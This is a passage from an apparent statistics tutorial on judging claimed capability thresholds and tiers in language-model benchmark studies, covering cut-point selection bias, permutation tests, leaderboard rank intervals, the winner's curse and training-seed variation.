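If *b* is zero, the curve is a hinge, flat up to *c* and rising after it. The formula that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted to MMLU scores has this shape, with *a* at the chance level. A hinge also suits the tipping point in pretraining loss where Du and colleagues found that scores bend upward. A hinge shows where scores start to improve, so a good fit is not evidence of a step.

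The last common choice is an S-shaped curve:

$$y = y_0 + \frac{h}{1+e^{-s(x-m)}}$$

The midpoint *m* of the S-curve is the cut point, and *s* is its steepness. The curve rises from 10% to 90% of its full height over a width of 2 ln 9 / *s*, or about 4.4/*s*, on the scale axis, whereas a step has zero width. The S-curve that Zhang and colleagues fitted to attainable accuracy did as well as a more flexible curve, so this shape is a reasonable default for a smooth trend.

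I fitted S-curves that start from zero to the load-balancer scores, against the logarithm of total parameters.

 The midpoints are about 1.9 billion for the exact-match rate and about 0.7 billion for F1.

| Method | Cut for F1 (billions) | Cut for exact-match rate (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Published line | 3 to 4 | 3 to 4 |
| Least-squares step | 1.7 to 2 | 3 to 4 |
| Midpoint of an S-curve | about 0.7 | about 1.9 |

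The midpoint is the size at which models are halfway to their final level, and the published line is roughly where they reach it. Someone choosing a model for the job would want the published line, but it is little help in determining when the skill begins to develop.

### The cost of choosing the best-looking cut

After finding a cut, researchers often test whether the models on either side differ. An ordinary p-value assumes that they chose the cut before seeing the scores. If they tried many cuts and kept the best one, they were more likely to find a difference by chance.

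Medical researchers have known about this problem for decades, because they often divide patients into high and low groups by some measurement. Altman (1998), in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, describes the usual procedure, in which the researcher tries each observed value as a cut, compares survival between the two groups, and reports the cut with the lowest p-value. When the measurement has no relation to survival, this procedure finds a "significant" difference about 40% of the time instead of 5%. Ten independent tests would give the same rate, since 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.40. A lowest p-value of 0.002 is about as strong evidence as an ordinary p-value of 0.05. Altman corrected two p-values from one breast cancer paper, 0.0224 to 0.29 and 0.0028 to 0.06.

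Donnini, Bellan and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced such a result in *TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma*. They measured how active one gene was in the tumours of three groups of patients with glioblastoma, a brain cancer. The gene's activity had no consistent relation to survival when they treated it as a continuous measure. They then searched for the best cut, which divided one group of 104 patients into 54 with high activity and 50 with low activity. The patients with high activity died at 1.83 times the rate of those with low activity, with a p-value of 0.0041. After a correction for the search, the p-value was 0.094.

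The corrected p-values for the other two groups were 0.498 and 0.700. A real threshold should fall in a similar place in each group, but the best cuts were at about the 25th, 50th and 67th percentiles of gene activity. In one group, high activity also seemed to protect patients.

A permutation test can make the correction for language models without special theory:

1. Search all the allowed cuts and record the largest difference, *T*.
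2. Shuffle the scores among the models, leaving the sizes in place.
3. Repeat the whole search on the shuffled scores and record the largest difference, *T*\*.
4. Do this *R* times, for example 9,999 times, and calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{T^* \ge T\}}{1 + R}$$

Here # is the number of shuffles that meet the condition. Each repeat of the search has to redo every choice that depended on the scores, including the minimum group size and the scale axis.

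For the load-balancer study, simple counting gives an upper limit on the result. By total parameters, seven models lie below the line and eight above, and every model above has a higher F1 than every model below. If size had no effect, any seven of the 15 models would be equally likely to have the lowest scores. There are 6,435 ways to choose seven, so a cut fixed beforehand would give this perfect split only once in 6,435 times. If the researchers would have accepted any cut with at least three models on each side, the chance is at most

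$$\sum_{k=3}^{12}\frac{1}{\binom{15}{k}} \approx 0.0072$$

or about 0.7%. The search makes the result up to 47 times less surprising, but it is still unlikely to be chance. The true figure is somewhat higher, because the 15 models come from only five families and siblings are not independent cases.

In smaller studies, a result is less likely to stay significant after correcting for the choice of cut point. With six models and a cut fixed beforehand, a perfect split into three and three has a 1 in 20 probability of occurring by chance. If the cut can fall anywhere that leaves at least two models on each side, the probability of a perfect split rises to 14%.

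### A smooth rise also separates the models

The permutation test's null hypothesis is that model size has no relation to performance. Rejecting it doesn't show whether performance rises smoothly with size or jumps at a step. If every larger model scores higher than every smaller one, all the models above any cut outscore all the models below it, so a smooth trend also produces a perfect split.

The load-balancer models split perfectly by F1 at five different cuts:

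| Cut between (billions of total parameters) | Highest F1 below | Lowest F1 above | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 and 0.6 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.500 | 0.621 | 0.121 |
| 1 and 1.7 | 0.656 | 0.667 | 0.011 |
| 1.7 and 2 | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.133 |
| 3 and 4 (published line) | 0.811 | 0.877 | 0.066 |

The gap at the published line is smaller than three of the gaps inside the lower group. The exact-match rates average 26% below the line and 91% above it, which looks more like a threshold, but the gap between the groups, from 0.500 to 0.688, is only three runs in 16. Equal gaps separate 0.000 from 0.188 in the lower group and 0.688 from 0.875 in the upper group.

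A step can also appear in one model family but not another. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that Qwen models jump past a pass mark that Llama models reach gradually.

A test for a step has to compare it with a smooth trend:

1. Fit a smooth curve and the best step to the real scores. Record *D*, the squared error of the curve minus that of the step. The better the step fits by comparison, the larger *D* is.
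2. Generate artificial scores from the fitted smooth curve at the sizes actually tested, with random variation added.
3. Fit both shapes to the artificial scores, repeating the search for a cut, and record *D* again.
4. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of artificial datasets in which *D* is at least as large as in the real one.

A small p-value means that a smooth trend would rarely make a step look so good. The random variation in the second stage should include both sampling noise from the benchmark items and differences in training recipe between models of the same size. If the artificial scores lie too close to the curve, ordinary differences between recipes will look like evidence for a step.

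The smooth curve also needs a limit on its steepness. Without one, an S-curve with a free floor can become as steep as a step, so it always fits at least as well as the step. One can cap the steepness, or estimate the width of the rise and check whether widths well above zero also fit the scores.

An S-curve that starts from zero has three adjustable numbers (height, midpoint and steepness), the same as a step (two levels and a cut). For the load-balancer scores, the S-curve's squared error is 0.12 on F1, compared with 0.37 for the best step, and 0.27 on exact match, compared with 0.34. The S-curve fits better on both measures, so there is no reason to prefer a step for these scores. On exact match, the fitted curve rises from 10% to 90% over about a fivefold range of model sizes.

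The best evidence for a sharper change comes from the Qwen3.5 models, which found exactly the right servers in 4 of 16 runs at 0.8 billion parameters, 6 at 2 billion and all 16 at 4 billion. Qwen3 models improved more evenly, with 3 at 0.6 billion, 8 at 1.7 billion and 15 at 4 billion. The study has no Qwen3.5 model between 2 and 4 billion, so the Qwen3.5 results fit either a jump or a steep, smooth rise.

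A simpler check is whether a flexible curve fits better than a straight line. Donnini and colleagues did this for their gene and found no departure from a straight line in any group of patients, which counts against a threshold. The check is less useful for benchmark scores because they level off near 0% and 100% even when the trend is smooth.

Comparing two smooth curves does not test for a step either. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) compares a power law with an S-curve using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). The BIC rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters, and a lower value is better. On tasks that required combining facts from a text, the S-curve had a BIC of 15.2 and the power law 18.7. On structured tasks, the power law had the lower BIC, at 12.4 against 14.8. The S-curve's advantage on the first set suggests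 that scores accelerate and then level off, but this can happen without a step.

### How precisely the scores can place the cut

If there is a step, the next matter is how well the study has located it. A confidence set contains every cut that fits almost as well as the best one, *ĉ*. With *n* models, Chen and Stengos keep all the cuts for which

$$n\,\frac{S(c)-S(\hat c)}{S(\hat c)} \le 7.35$$

The number 7.35 gives 95% confidence in large samples when the step is small compared with the noise. For larger steps with normally distributed errors, the set is wider than 95% confidence requires. With 15 models, 7.35 is only a rough guide.

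For the load-balancer scores, again with at least three models on each side, the rule gives a set from 2 to 4 billion total parameters for the exact-match rate and from 0.8 to 4 billion for F1. Reporting these ranges would give readers more information than reporting a single number near 3 billion.

No calculation can make the set narrower than the gap between two tested sizes. In a noiseless example from Chen and Stengos, every case below the threshold has one value and every case above it has another, yet the data show only that the threshold lies between the two nearest cases. The method assumes many cases close to the threshold on both sides. In Lee and Wang's housing example, neighbourhoods can have any minority share, so a large sample will include some near the tipping point. But language models come in a few standard sizes, and testing more models of the same sizes does not fill the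 gaps.

The moral self-correction threshold of 3.8 billion parameters, for example, could lie anywhere down to 1 billion, the next smaller size tested. A fitted curve can hide such a gap by giving an exact figure inside it. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning* estimates a threshold of about 50 billion active parameters from models with 8, 12 and 13 billion, plus one published result at 70 billion. It calls the estimate highly speculative and recommends testing dense models between 30 and 70 billion.

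Reporting a threshold as a range between two neighbouring tested values avoids false precision. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) does this for the smallest flaw that a model can detect in a mechanical problem. The upper end of the range is the smallest tested flaw size at which the model rejected at least half the cases and also did so at every larger size. Several models rejected most cases even at the smallest size they were tested on, so their ranges have no lower end. For example, the threshold is "below 0.01%" for Opus 5.5 and "below 0.3%" for Sonnet 5.5. This doesn't show that Opus 5.5 is more sensitive, because Sonnet 5.5 wasn't tested on the smaller flaws.

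Measurements along a single training run can be much closer together. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) fitted S-curves to the scores of OLMo-2-7B as it trained on more text, and recorded where each curve crossed a fixed pass mark. To get confidence intervals, it resampled the test items 300 times and refitted the curves each time. On multiple-choice questions about combinations the model had not been shown, the crossing came at 1,464 billion tokens, with an interval from 1,270 to 1,675 billion. With a new set of items, it came at 1,790 billion, outside the interval. Resampling one set of items doesn't account for differences between sets or between training runs.

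Detecting a threshold is also easier than locating it. All the models contribute evidence that large ones differ from small ones, but only those near the cut point help locate it. The load-balancer study can therefore provide strong evidence that size matters and still leave the cut point uncertain by a factor of two to five.

### The load-balancer threshold in active parameters

The published threshold splits the models perfectly only if size is counted in total parameters, but Chauhan and Pendyala state it in active parameters. No cut by active parameters separates the groups, because Gemma 4 E2B succeeds with 2 billion and Granite 4.0 Micro falls short with 3 billion. If models with exactly 3 billion count as above the threshold, seven models again fall below it and eight above, with one exception on each side. A cut fixed beforehand would divide the models at least this well in 57 of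 the 6,435 possible arrangements (0.9%), so active parameter count still matters.

Chauhan and Pendyala acknowledge both exceptions. They call the boundary approximate "rather than a sharp parameter law" and keep 3 billion as the closest single-number summary. This is a weaker claim than saying there is a step, and their results support it fairly well.

The division also depends on combining precision and recall, because neither measure separates the two groups by itself. Granite 4.0 Micro ties for first place on recall because it cut off every faulty server, but a third of the servers it cut off were healthy, which lowers its F1 to 0.800. Qwen3 30B-A3B never cut off a healthy server but missed 22% of the faulty ones, for an F1 of 0.877. Qwen3 1.7B has perfect precision, as do all eight models above the line.

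A model also gets credit for cutting off a faulty server even if it later reconnects that server. In 149 runs across all the models, the model isolated exactly the right servers at some point, but in 83 of these it had undone the decision by the end. Scoring the final state instead could move the threshold.

Chauhan and Pendyala note further limits. Every run used the same random seed, so the results don't show how much a model's score would vary between repeated runs. They also used one fixed set of instructions, so they cannot separate a model's ability from its response to that wording. The families are also unevenly spread, with all three Granite models below the line and all three Gemma models above it. Testing a Granite model with 8 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 1 billion would help show how much of the gap is due to size.

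## Dividing models into tiers and testing whether they differ

Many studies sort models into tiers and compare the tiers' average scores, rather than looking for a cutoff on a scale axis. Some define the tiers before seeing any scores, using parameter counts or developers' labels such as "mini" and "flash". Others define them from the scores, as when a researcher looks at a ranking and notices a strong group and a weak one. An ordinary significance test is invalid for tiers based on the scores, because it assumes that the scores did not determine the groups.

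### Tiers that come from the scores

Suppose a researcher takes ten equally able models and labels the five with the highest scores strong and the other five weak. A rank test will give a p-value of 0.008 whatever the scores were, because only 2 of the 252 ways to label five of the ten models strong separate the scores completely. On a 50-item test where every model has a true accuracy of 50%, the groups' mean scores would differ by about 10 percentage points on average if the models' errors were independent, and by about 7 if they correlated at 0.5.

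Biologists run into this problem when they sort cells into types by gene activity and then test whether the types differ in gene activity. Gao, Bien and Witten simulated it in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (2022), using 100 random points that had no real groups. They divided the points into three clusters with a standard algorithm, then compared two of the clusters with an ordinary test. Across 2,000 such datasets, the test produced far too many small p-values.

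Testing the tiers on fresh data may not prevent false positives. Gao and colleagues also tried finding the clusters in one part of the data and testing them in the rest, but the false positives remained because they assigned each new point to a cluster by its value. A study that sorted 20 new models into strong and weak by their scores, then tested whether the two groups' scores differed, would make the same mistake.

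Testing the same models on new items does help, as long as the groups stay fixed. A researcher can group the models by their scores on half of the items and compare the same groups on the other half, so that luck in the first-half scores does not carry over into the comparison.

If no fresh items are available, a post-selection test can correct for the way the groups arose. Gao and colleagues define its p-value as

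$$p = P\big(D \ge d \;\big|\; \text{the algorithm finds these same groups}\big)$$

Here *d* is the observed distance between the two group averages, and *D* is the distance that chance would produce if the groups had equal true averages. To calculate this, they move the two groups closer together or further apart, leave everything else in the data unchanged, and record the distances at which the algorithm would still find the same groups. In one of their examples, the groups were 4 units apart and the algorithm would have found them at any distance above 2.8. The test therefore measures how unusual a distance of 4 is among chance distances above 2.8.

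The correction can be large. Suppose two averages differ by 2.5 standard errors, and the algorithm would have separated the groups only if they differed by at least 2. The ordinary p-value is 0.012. Chance produces a difference of at least 2 standard errors 4.6% of the time, so the corrected p-value is 0.012/0.046, or about 0.27.

The published method assumes that observations are independent and have normally distributed errors with equal variance. Models that answer the same items have correlated errors, so a benchmark study would need to adapt the method. Simulation is probably easier. Researchers can generate scores for equally able models on shared items, repeat the whole grouping procedure on each simulated dataset, and count how often it produces a gap at least as large as the observed one.

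Even a valid test can show only that the two groups differ in average ability. A smooth rise in ability would also produce this difference, as it does when models are split by scale, so the difference is not evidence of a gap between the groups.

### Thousands of items, four models

Fixing the tiers in advance avoids the selection problem, but the study still has to count its evidence correctly. If each tier has *M* models and each model answers *n* items, the standard error of the difference between the tier averages is roughly

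$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{2}{M}\left(s^2 + \frac{v}{n}\right)}$$

where *s* is the standard deviation of true accuracy among models in the same tier and *v* is the variance of a single answer. The formula ignores the benefit of shared items. More items shrink *v*/*n* but have no effect on *s*.

Suppose each tier has two models, *s* is 10 points and accuracy is near 50%. The standard error is 11.2 points with 100 items and 10.0 points with 10,000. Treating all 20,000 answers in each tier as separate cases would give a standard error of 0.5 points, which is 20 times too small. That test would correctly show that these four models differ on items of this kind, but a claim about tiers also covers untested models.

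A test that shuffles the tier labels cannot produce a small p-value when each tier has only a few models. Four models can be split into two labelled tiers of two in only six ways, so even a perfect separation has a two-sided p-value of 1/3. The lowest possible p-value is 0.10 with three models per tier and 0.029 with four.

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, compared two models per tier. The study asked whether models reason worse when they must write their answers in JSON, a rigid format with labelled fields. Fan suspected that the format costs little when a model has capacity to spare and a lot when the task already stretches it. On 100 hard competition mathematics problems, average accuracy was:

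| Model | Tier | Free reasoning | JSON | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Strong | 89.3% | 88.7% | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | Strong | 56.2% | 44.0% | 12.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Weak | 88.7% | 52.5% | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Weak | 62.3% | 34.3% | 28.0 |

The problems provide strong evidence about individual models. For Haiku, the p-value for the loss is below 0.0001. The strong tier lost 6 points on average and the weak tier 32, but with only four models, even this perfect separation has a p-value of 1/3.

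The tier labels are also questionable. Fan defines capability as accuracy with free reasoning on these problems, and by that definition GPT-4o is the weakest of the four models and Haiku almost equals Sonnet. If Sonnet and Haiku formed the strong tier, the two tiers' average losses would be nearly the same, at 18 and 20 points. On another benchmark, MMLU-Pro, both Anthropic models gained a little from JSON and both OpenAI models lost at least 10 points, so grouping by developer separates the models there better than grouping by tier.

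The study's main statistical test uses a continuous measure of capability, each model's average accuracy on the other hard benchmarks. It asks whether the cost of JSON depends on that measure. The answer changes with the unit of analysis:

| Unit of analysis | Number of units | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Single answers | 4,772 | 0.0000039 |
| Answers grouped by model and benchmark | 16 groups | 0.0038 |
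| One value per model and benchmark | 16 values | 0.047 |

All three rows come from the same four models. With one value per model, even a perfect match between the ranking by capability and the ranking by loss would have a two-sided p-value of 0.083. Fan has better evidence for part of the mechanism, from an experiment that doesn't need tiers because it compares each model with itself. Letting models reason first and format afterwards recovered at least 80% of the loss in Haiku and GPT-4o-mini.

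### One outlier among twelve models

*Evaluating Developmental Cognition Capabilities of LLMs* (Xiao, Noh and Gonzalez-Franco, 2026) tested twelve models on their ability to apply the psychologist Robert Kegan's theory, which describes stages in how adults make sense of experience. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 138 sets of questionnaire answers in the voice of people at known stages, and each model had to identify the stage for each set. The researchers classed Claude 4.5 Haiku, GPT 5 Mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash as compact and the other nine models as frontier.

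Mistral 3 Large got 48.6% right, the lowest score of the nine models. Xiao and colleagues analyzed accuracy with and without it and reached the same conclusion both times, that people in transition between two stages were harder to classify than people clearly at one stage. However, they report no effect of tier on accuracy.

The comparison of tiers depends heavily on one outlier, Mistral. In the table of results, the compact models average 80.7%, while the frontier models average 89.2% with Mistral and 94.3% without it. A rank test on the twelve accuracies gives a p-value of about 0.15, and dropping Mistral lowers it to 0.048. A researcher who removed Mistral because it scored too low for its tier would turn an inconclusive result into a significant one. Removing a model is safe when the reason doesn't depend on its score, for example if a software fault cut off its answers.

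Xiao and colleagues do test the tiers on a different measure, how often a model placed someone at too high a stage. They report 12.7% for compact models and 1.8% for frontier models, with a p-value of 0.001. But the three models they call compact average 14.0% in their table, and the average is 12.7% only if Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.6 also count as compact. Those two were the least accurate frontier models apart from Mistral, so moving them makes the frontier tier look better. With the tiers as defined, the frontier average is 5.5% and a rank test gives a p-value of about 0.04. Compact models probably do overestimate more often, but the evidence is much weaker than reported.

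The same paper compares 18 frontier and 11 compact models on questionnaire answers they write themselves. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the frontier models' answers 0.4 of a stage higher on average than the compact models'. Newer models also tended to get higher ratings, so a comparison of tiers has to account for release dates.

### Comparing neighbouring tiers

With more than two tiers, researchers often compare each tier with the next one up and look for the largest difference. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, did this with 49 models from eight families. The models took part in emotional support conversations, and other language models graded their behaviour from 1 to 10. The difference between neighbouring tiers is Cliff's delta:

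$$\delta = P(X > Y) - P(X < Y)$$

Here *X* is a random score from the higher tier and *Y* a random score from the lower one. A value of 0 means that neither tier tends to score higher, and 1 means that every score in the higher tier is above every score in the lower one.

The 49 models fall into 34 tiers, so at least 19 tiers contain a single model. Huang and colleagues compute their confidence intervals by resampling the conversation scenarios, so the intervals account for the choice of scenarios but not for differences between models in the same tier. Those differences cannot be measured in a tier with only one model.

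A significant difference between neighbouring size tiers is also weak evidence that a skill emerges suddenly. Suppose the average score rises by half a point from each tier to the next, and scores vary between conversations with a standard deviation of one point. Cliff's delta is then about 0.28 for every neighbouring pair. With 210 conversations per tier, each difference would be nearly five standard errors from zero, even though the average scores rise in a straight line.

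A study can make the opposite mistake too. If the gain from small to medium models is not significant and the gain from medium to large models is, it is tempting to say that the skill appears in the large ones. But a jump means that one gain is larger than the other, so the study has to test the difference between the gains:

$$(y_{\text{large}} - y_{\text{medium}}) - (y_{\text{medium}} - y_{\text{small}})$$

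If the three scores have independent errors of equal size, the standard error of the difference between the two successive gains is 1.7 times that of a single gain. A study with just enough data to detect a gain therefore usually has too little to determine whether the gain is unusually large.

Huang and colleagues set a stricter standard for what they call strong emergence. Three methods must each find a change with a p-value below 0.01: fitting a power law with a break, searching for a change point, and looking for an elbow in a flexible curve. Requiring all three guards against the quirks of any one method. But they all use the same scores, so their results are not independent, and two of them can mistake a bend in a smooth curve for a sharp change.

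The number of comparisons matters as well. If the 34 tiers belong to eight separate families, there are 26 pairs of neighbours for each behaviour. With no real differences and independent tests, there is a 74% chance that at least one pair would reach *p* < 0.05. Three corrections are common:

- The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of the 26 pairs would need a p-value below 0.0019.
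- Holm's method starts at the same level for the smallest p-value but relaxes the requirement slightly after each success (0.05/26, then 0.05/25, and so on). It gives the same protection and finds at least as many differences.
- The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. It sorts the *m* p-values and accepts all of them up to the last one that satisfies *p*<sub>(*k*)</sub> ≤ 0.05*k*/*m*, where *k* is its place in the list.

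Huang and colleagues use the Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg corrections. Bonferroni or Holm is the better choice for a claim that a skill begins at a particular boundary, since one false finding would invalidate it. Benjamini–Hochberg is good for choosing boundaries to retest. None of these corrections changes the unit of analysis, so if each tier has one model, a corrected p-value still applies only to those two models.

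Their study also shows that comparing groups of models can mislead when the groups differ in more than the factor of interest. An earlier comparison between models had suggested that reasoning modes make emotional support worse. When the team switched reasoning on and off within each of 11 models, none got significantly worse and the average change was close to zero, so they withdrew the claim.

### Building tiers from rank intervals

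Researchers who want tiers from a leaderboard can at least let the uncertainty in the ranking decide where one ends. *SOTA or Luck?* introduces a procedure for this called RULER (Rank Uncertainty and Leaderboard Evaluation Report). It works from a table showing which entry solved which task:

1. Draw a random sample of the tasks, allowing repeats. From a benchmark with *N* tasks, take about *N*<sup>0.9</sup>, which is 268 out of 500.
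2. Score every entry on the sampled tasks and rank them.
3. Repeat this 5,000 times and count how often each entry lands at each rank.
4. For each entry, drop the best 10% and the worst 10% of its ranks. What remains is its 80% rank interval.
5. Start the top tier with the leader's interval. Go down the leaderboard and add each entry whose interval shares at least one rank with the intervals of all entries already in the tier. When an entry doesn't, start a new tier with it.

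RULER sorted the 173 entries on a February 2026 leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, into 15 tiers. Two entries tied for first place with 79.2%. Both had rank intervals from 1 to 6, and the third entry's ran from 1 to 7. The fourth entry's ran from 2 to 13, which left ranks 2 to 6 in common. Further entries narrowed the overlap until, with 13 entries in the top tier, only rank 6 remained.

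The sample is smaller than the benchmark because ordinary resampling treats small chance gaps in the original scores of nearly tied entries as real differences. A smaller sample adds enough noise to outweigh those gaps, so these entries swap places as they would on a new set of tasks. The rank intervals are probably somewhat too wide because they describe rankings based on 268 tasks rather than 500.

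The size of the top tier also depends on the confidence level. It has 13 entries with 80% intervals, 15 with 90%, 24 with 95% and 29 with 99%. At the 80% level, the 14th entry falls outside the tier because its interval does not include rank 6, but it may be practically tied with the 13th. Each entry combines a language model with software that lets it edit and test code, and the entries are not independent, since three of the top seven use Claude 4.5 Opus.

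### The winner's curse

The tendency of noise to inflate leading scores has a name, the winner's curse. It comes from auctions, in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. For the entry at rank *k*, the average overstatement is

$$b(k) = \operatorname{E}\big[\text{observed score} - \text{true score of the entry at rank } k\big]$$

RULER estimates this overstatement from the same random samples of tasks. In each sample, it takes the entry that came *k*-th and subtracts its score on the full benchmark from its score in the sample. It then averages these differences and multiplies the average by √(*m*/*N*), where *m* is the number of tasks in each sample, because smaller samples are noisier and exaggerate the overstatement.

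For the two leaders on SWE-bench Verified, the estimate is 0.9 points, which lowers their scores from 79.2% to 78.3%. This correction is about as large as a typical new record. The top score rose 13 times during 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of the rises were smaller than 0.9. The correction is larger on short benchmarks. On a 50-task test of instruction following, it lowers the leader's score by 3.9 points, and 19 of 81 models share the top tier.

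The team tested RULER by choosing leaders on half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring them again on the other half. Averaged over 14 benchmarks, the bias in the leader's score was 2.4 points before the correction and 0.7 points after it. A benchmark would need about four times as many tasks to halve the uncorrected bias.

The bias affects every tier defined by the scores. Luck raises scores near the top of a ranking and lowers those near the bottom, so it exaggerates the difference between the top and bottom tiers.

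### Looking at the ranking before the test is finished

Ordinary rank intervals are valid if researchers calculate them once, after a number of items chosen in advance. In practice, people check a leaderboard as results come in and may stop when the order looks clear, and each check adds another chance of error. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally accurate models on 2,000 items and checked the ranking 200 times. Rank intervals with a nominal error rate of 5% were wrong at least once in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the test used to construct them. With one planned check, they were wrong in fewer than 4% of runs.

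The alternative that Khosravi and Huo propose is valid at every look, and it works like a series of bets. For each pair of models, an imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes a fraction *λ* of it on model A outscoring model B on the next item. If *x<sub>A</sub>* and *x<sub>B</sub>* are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the wealth after item *t* is

$$W_t = W_{t-1}\big(1 + \lambda\,(x_A - x_B)\big)$$

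With *λ* = 0.25, the wealth grows by a quarter when only A is right, shrinks by a quarter when only B is right, and otherwise stays the same. If A is no better than B, the gambler cannot expect to make money, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. This holds however often the wealth is checked, so a wealth of 20 shows at the 5% level that A is better. Nobody knows the best stake in advance, so the method averages the wealth of five gamblers with stakes from 0.03 to 0.5.

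To rank many models, Khosravi and Huo consider every possible order, including ties. They discard an order once the bets against it have an average wealth of 20, and they report only the comparisons that are the same in all the remaining orders. Eight models have 545,835 possible orders, so larger leaderboards need a simpler rule, which requires a wealth of 7,600 for 20 models and about 3.1 million for 395. Wealth grows exponentially when one model is better, so reaching 3.1 million takes only about five times as many items as reaching 20.

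Counting the certified differences gives each model a rank interval. If 4 of 20 models are certified as better than a given model and 10 as worse, its rank is between 5 and 10. A model's tier is one more than the length of the longest chain of certified differences above it. For example, if A is certified as better than B, and B as better than C, then C is in tier 3 or a worse tier. In the simulation with six equal models, this method produced a false result in 1.6% of runs.

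Khosravi and Huo also applied the method to the answers of 395 open models from a January 2024 snapshot of a public leaderboard. Halfway through the 14,042 questions of MMLU, the method had ordered half of the 190 pairs among the top twenty models, and those models formed 3.0 tiers on average over 50 random question orders. Identifying only the top three, a coarser result, took 6.2% of the work of fully evaluating all 395 models, because researchers could stop testing each model once it was clearly inside or outside the top three.

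### What the number of tiers depends on

Halfway through MMLU, the full set of 395 models formed 21.2 tiers on average. By the end, there were 225. The number grew because the additional answers let the method separate models with smaller differences, not because the models had changed or new gaps had opened between them.

The 225 tiers concern those 14,042 questions and nothing else. Once every model has answered every question, its score on that benchmark is a known number with no sampling error. For a fixed benchmark of *N* questions asked in random order, the standard error of the difference between two models after *t* questions is

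$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{V}{t}\cdot\frac{N-t}{N-1}}$$

where *V* is the variance of the difference on one question. At *t* = *N* it is zero. If the questions are instead a sample from a larger pool, the second factor disappears, and uncertainty remains even after the last question.

Khosravi and Huo also counted tiers in that second way, with Holm's correction and a single look at the end. For the same 395 models, the results were:

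| Benchmark | Questions | Tiers at halfway (fixed benchmark) | Tiers at the end (fixed benchmark) | Tiers at the end (sample from a larger pool) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 21.2 | 225 | 26 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 20.4 | 165 | 24 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 10.8 | 124 | 14 |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 4.2 | 53 | 5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 6.8 | 68 | 8 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.1 | 69 | 13 |

Someone who only wants to know how these models rank on MMLU can use the 225 tiers. A claim about a skill, such as knowledge or reasoning, also has to hold for questions that aren't in the benchmark, so the relevant figure is 26 tiers. That figure applies only to these 395 models and to questions like the ones in MMLU.

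Neither count is evidence of natural gaps, because evenly spread models would also form tiers. Suppose the true accuracies of several hundred models run from 25% to 75% with no gaps. After correction for so many comparisons, two models must differ by about five standard errors to count as different. With 100 questions and a correlation of 0.5 between models, that difference is about 25 points, which allows three tiers. With 10,000 questions, it is 2.5 points, which allows 21. The number of tiers grows roughly as the square root of the number of questions.

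The number of tiers also depends on which models the leaderboard includes. Halfway through MMLU, twenty models spread across the whole ranking formed 11.2 tiers, compared with 3.0 for the top twenty. More questions can show that two neighbouring models differ, but finding out whether other models would score between them requires testing more models.

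## Variation between training runs of the same size

Training the same model again from a different seed can show how much its performance varies by chance. The seed is the number that sets the model's initial parameters and usually the order of its training text. Each repeat takes as much compute as the original, so most comparisons have only one training run per size, and a gap between two sizes may be due to an unlucky run at one and a lucky run at the other. Retesting a trained model on the same items cannot reveal this, because every answer comes from the same run.

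Pretraining loss is nearly the same from run to run. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), five 300-million-parameter models that differed only in their seeds had losses with a standard deviation of about 0.008. Benchmark scores vary more. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) reports random variation of 2 to 4% in accuracy among 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens.

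Sometimes a training run ends with much worse performance than other runs of the same model. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes eight runs of one model trained with an ordinary recipe. Five reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) between 19.0 and 19.7. The other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. A team that trained this model only once would have had a three in eight chance of getting a bad run.

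### Skills that only some runs learn

Zhao and colleagues trained small networks from 200 random seeds per size for addition and 250 for counting, to see the full range of results at each size. The addition networks were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit numbers. The counting networks were trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested on sequences of 60. The researchers varied depth (the number of layers) and width separately, and measured width in attention heads, the parts of a layer that select which earlier tokens to use.

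Every run of the smallest networks failed to add the longer numbers. At many larger sizes, the runs split into two clusters, one scoring near zero and the other scoring well. The share of runs that scored above 20% rose gradually with size, and so did the average score of those runs. But the most common score jumped at the size where the successful cluster became larger than the failed one. A study with one run per size will usually get a score close to the most common one, so it is likely to show a jump too.

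On the counting task, average accuracy fell and then recovered as the networks grew wider, even though accuracy among successful runs kept rising. The average dipped because a smaller share of runs succeeded. A U-shaped scaling curve can therefore result from changes in how often training succeeds, even if no item becomes harder for larger models.

Training a full language model 80 times would have cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it. They took Qwen2.5 models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU practice questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture with the 0.5-billion model:

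| Share of MMLU questions in the mixture | Accuracy of the 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most near 0% |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| Over 20% | All at about 25% or more |

Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so a run near 0% had not learned to reply with one of them. Success here mostly reflects whether a run learned the answer format.

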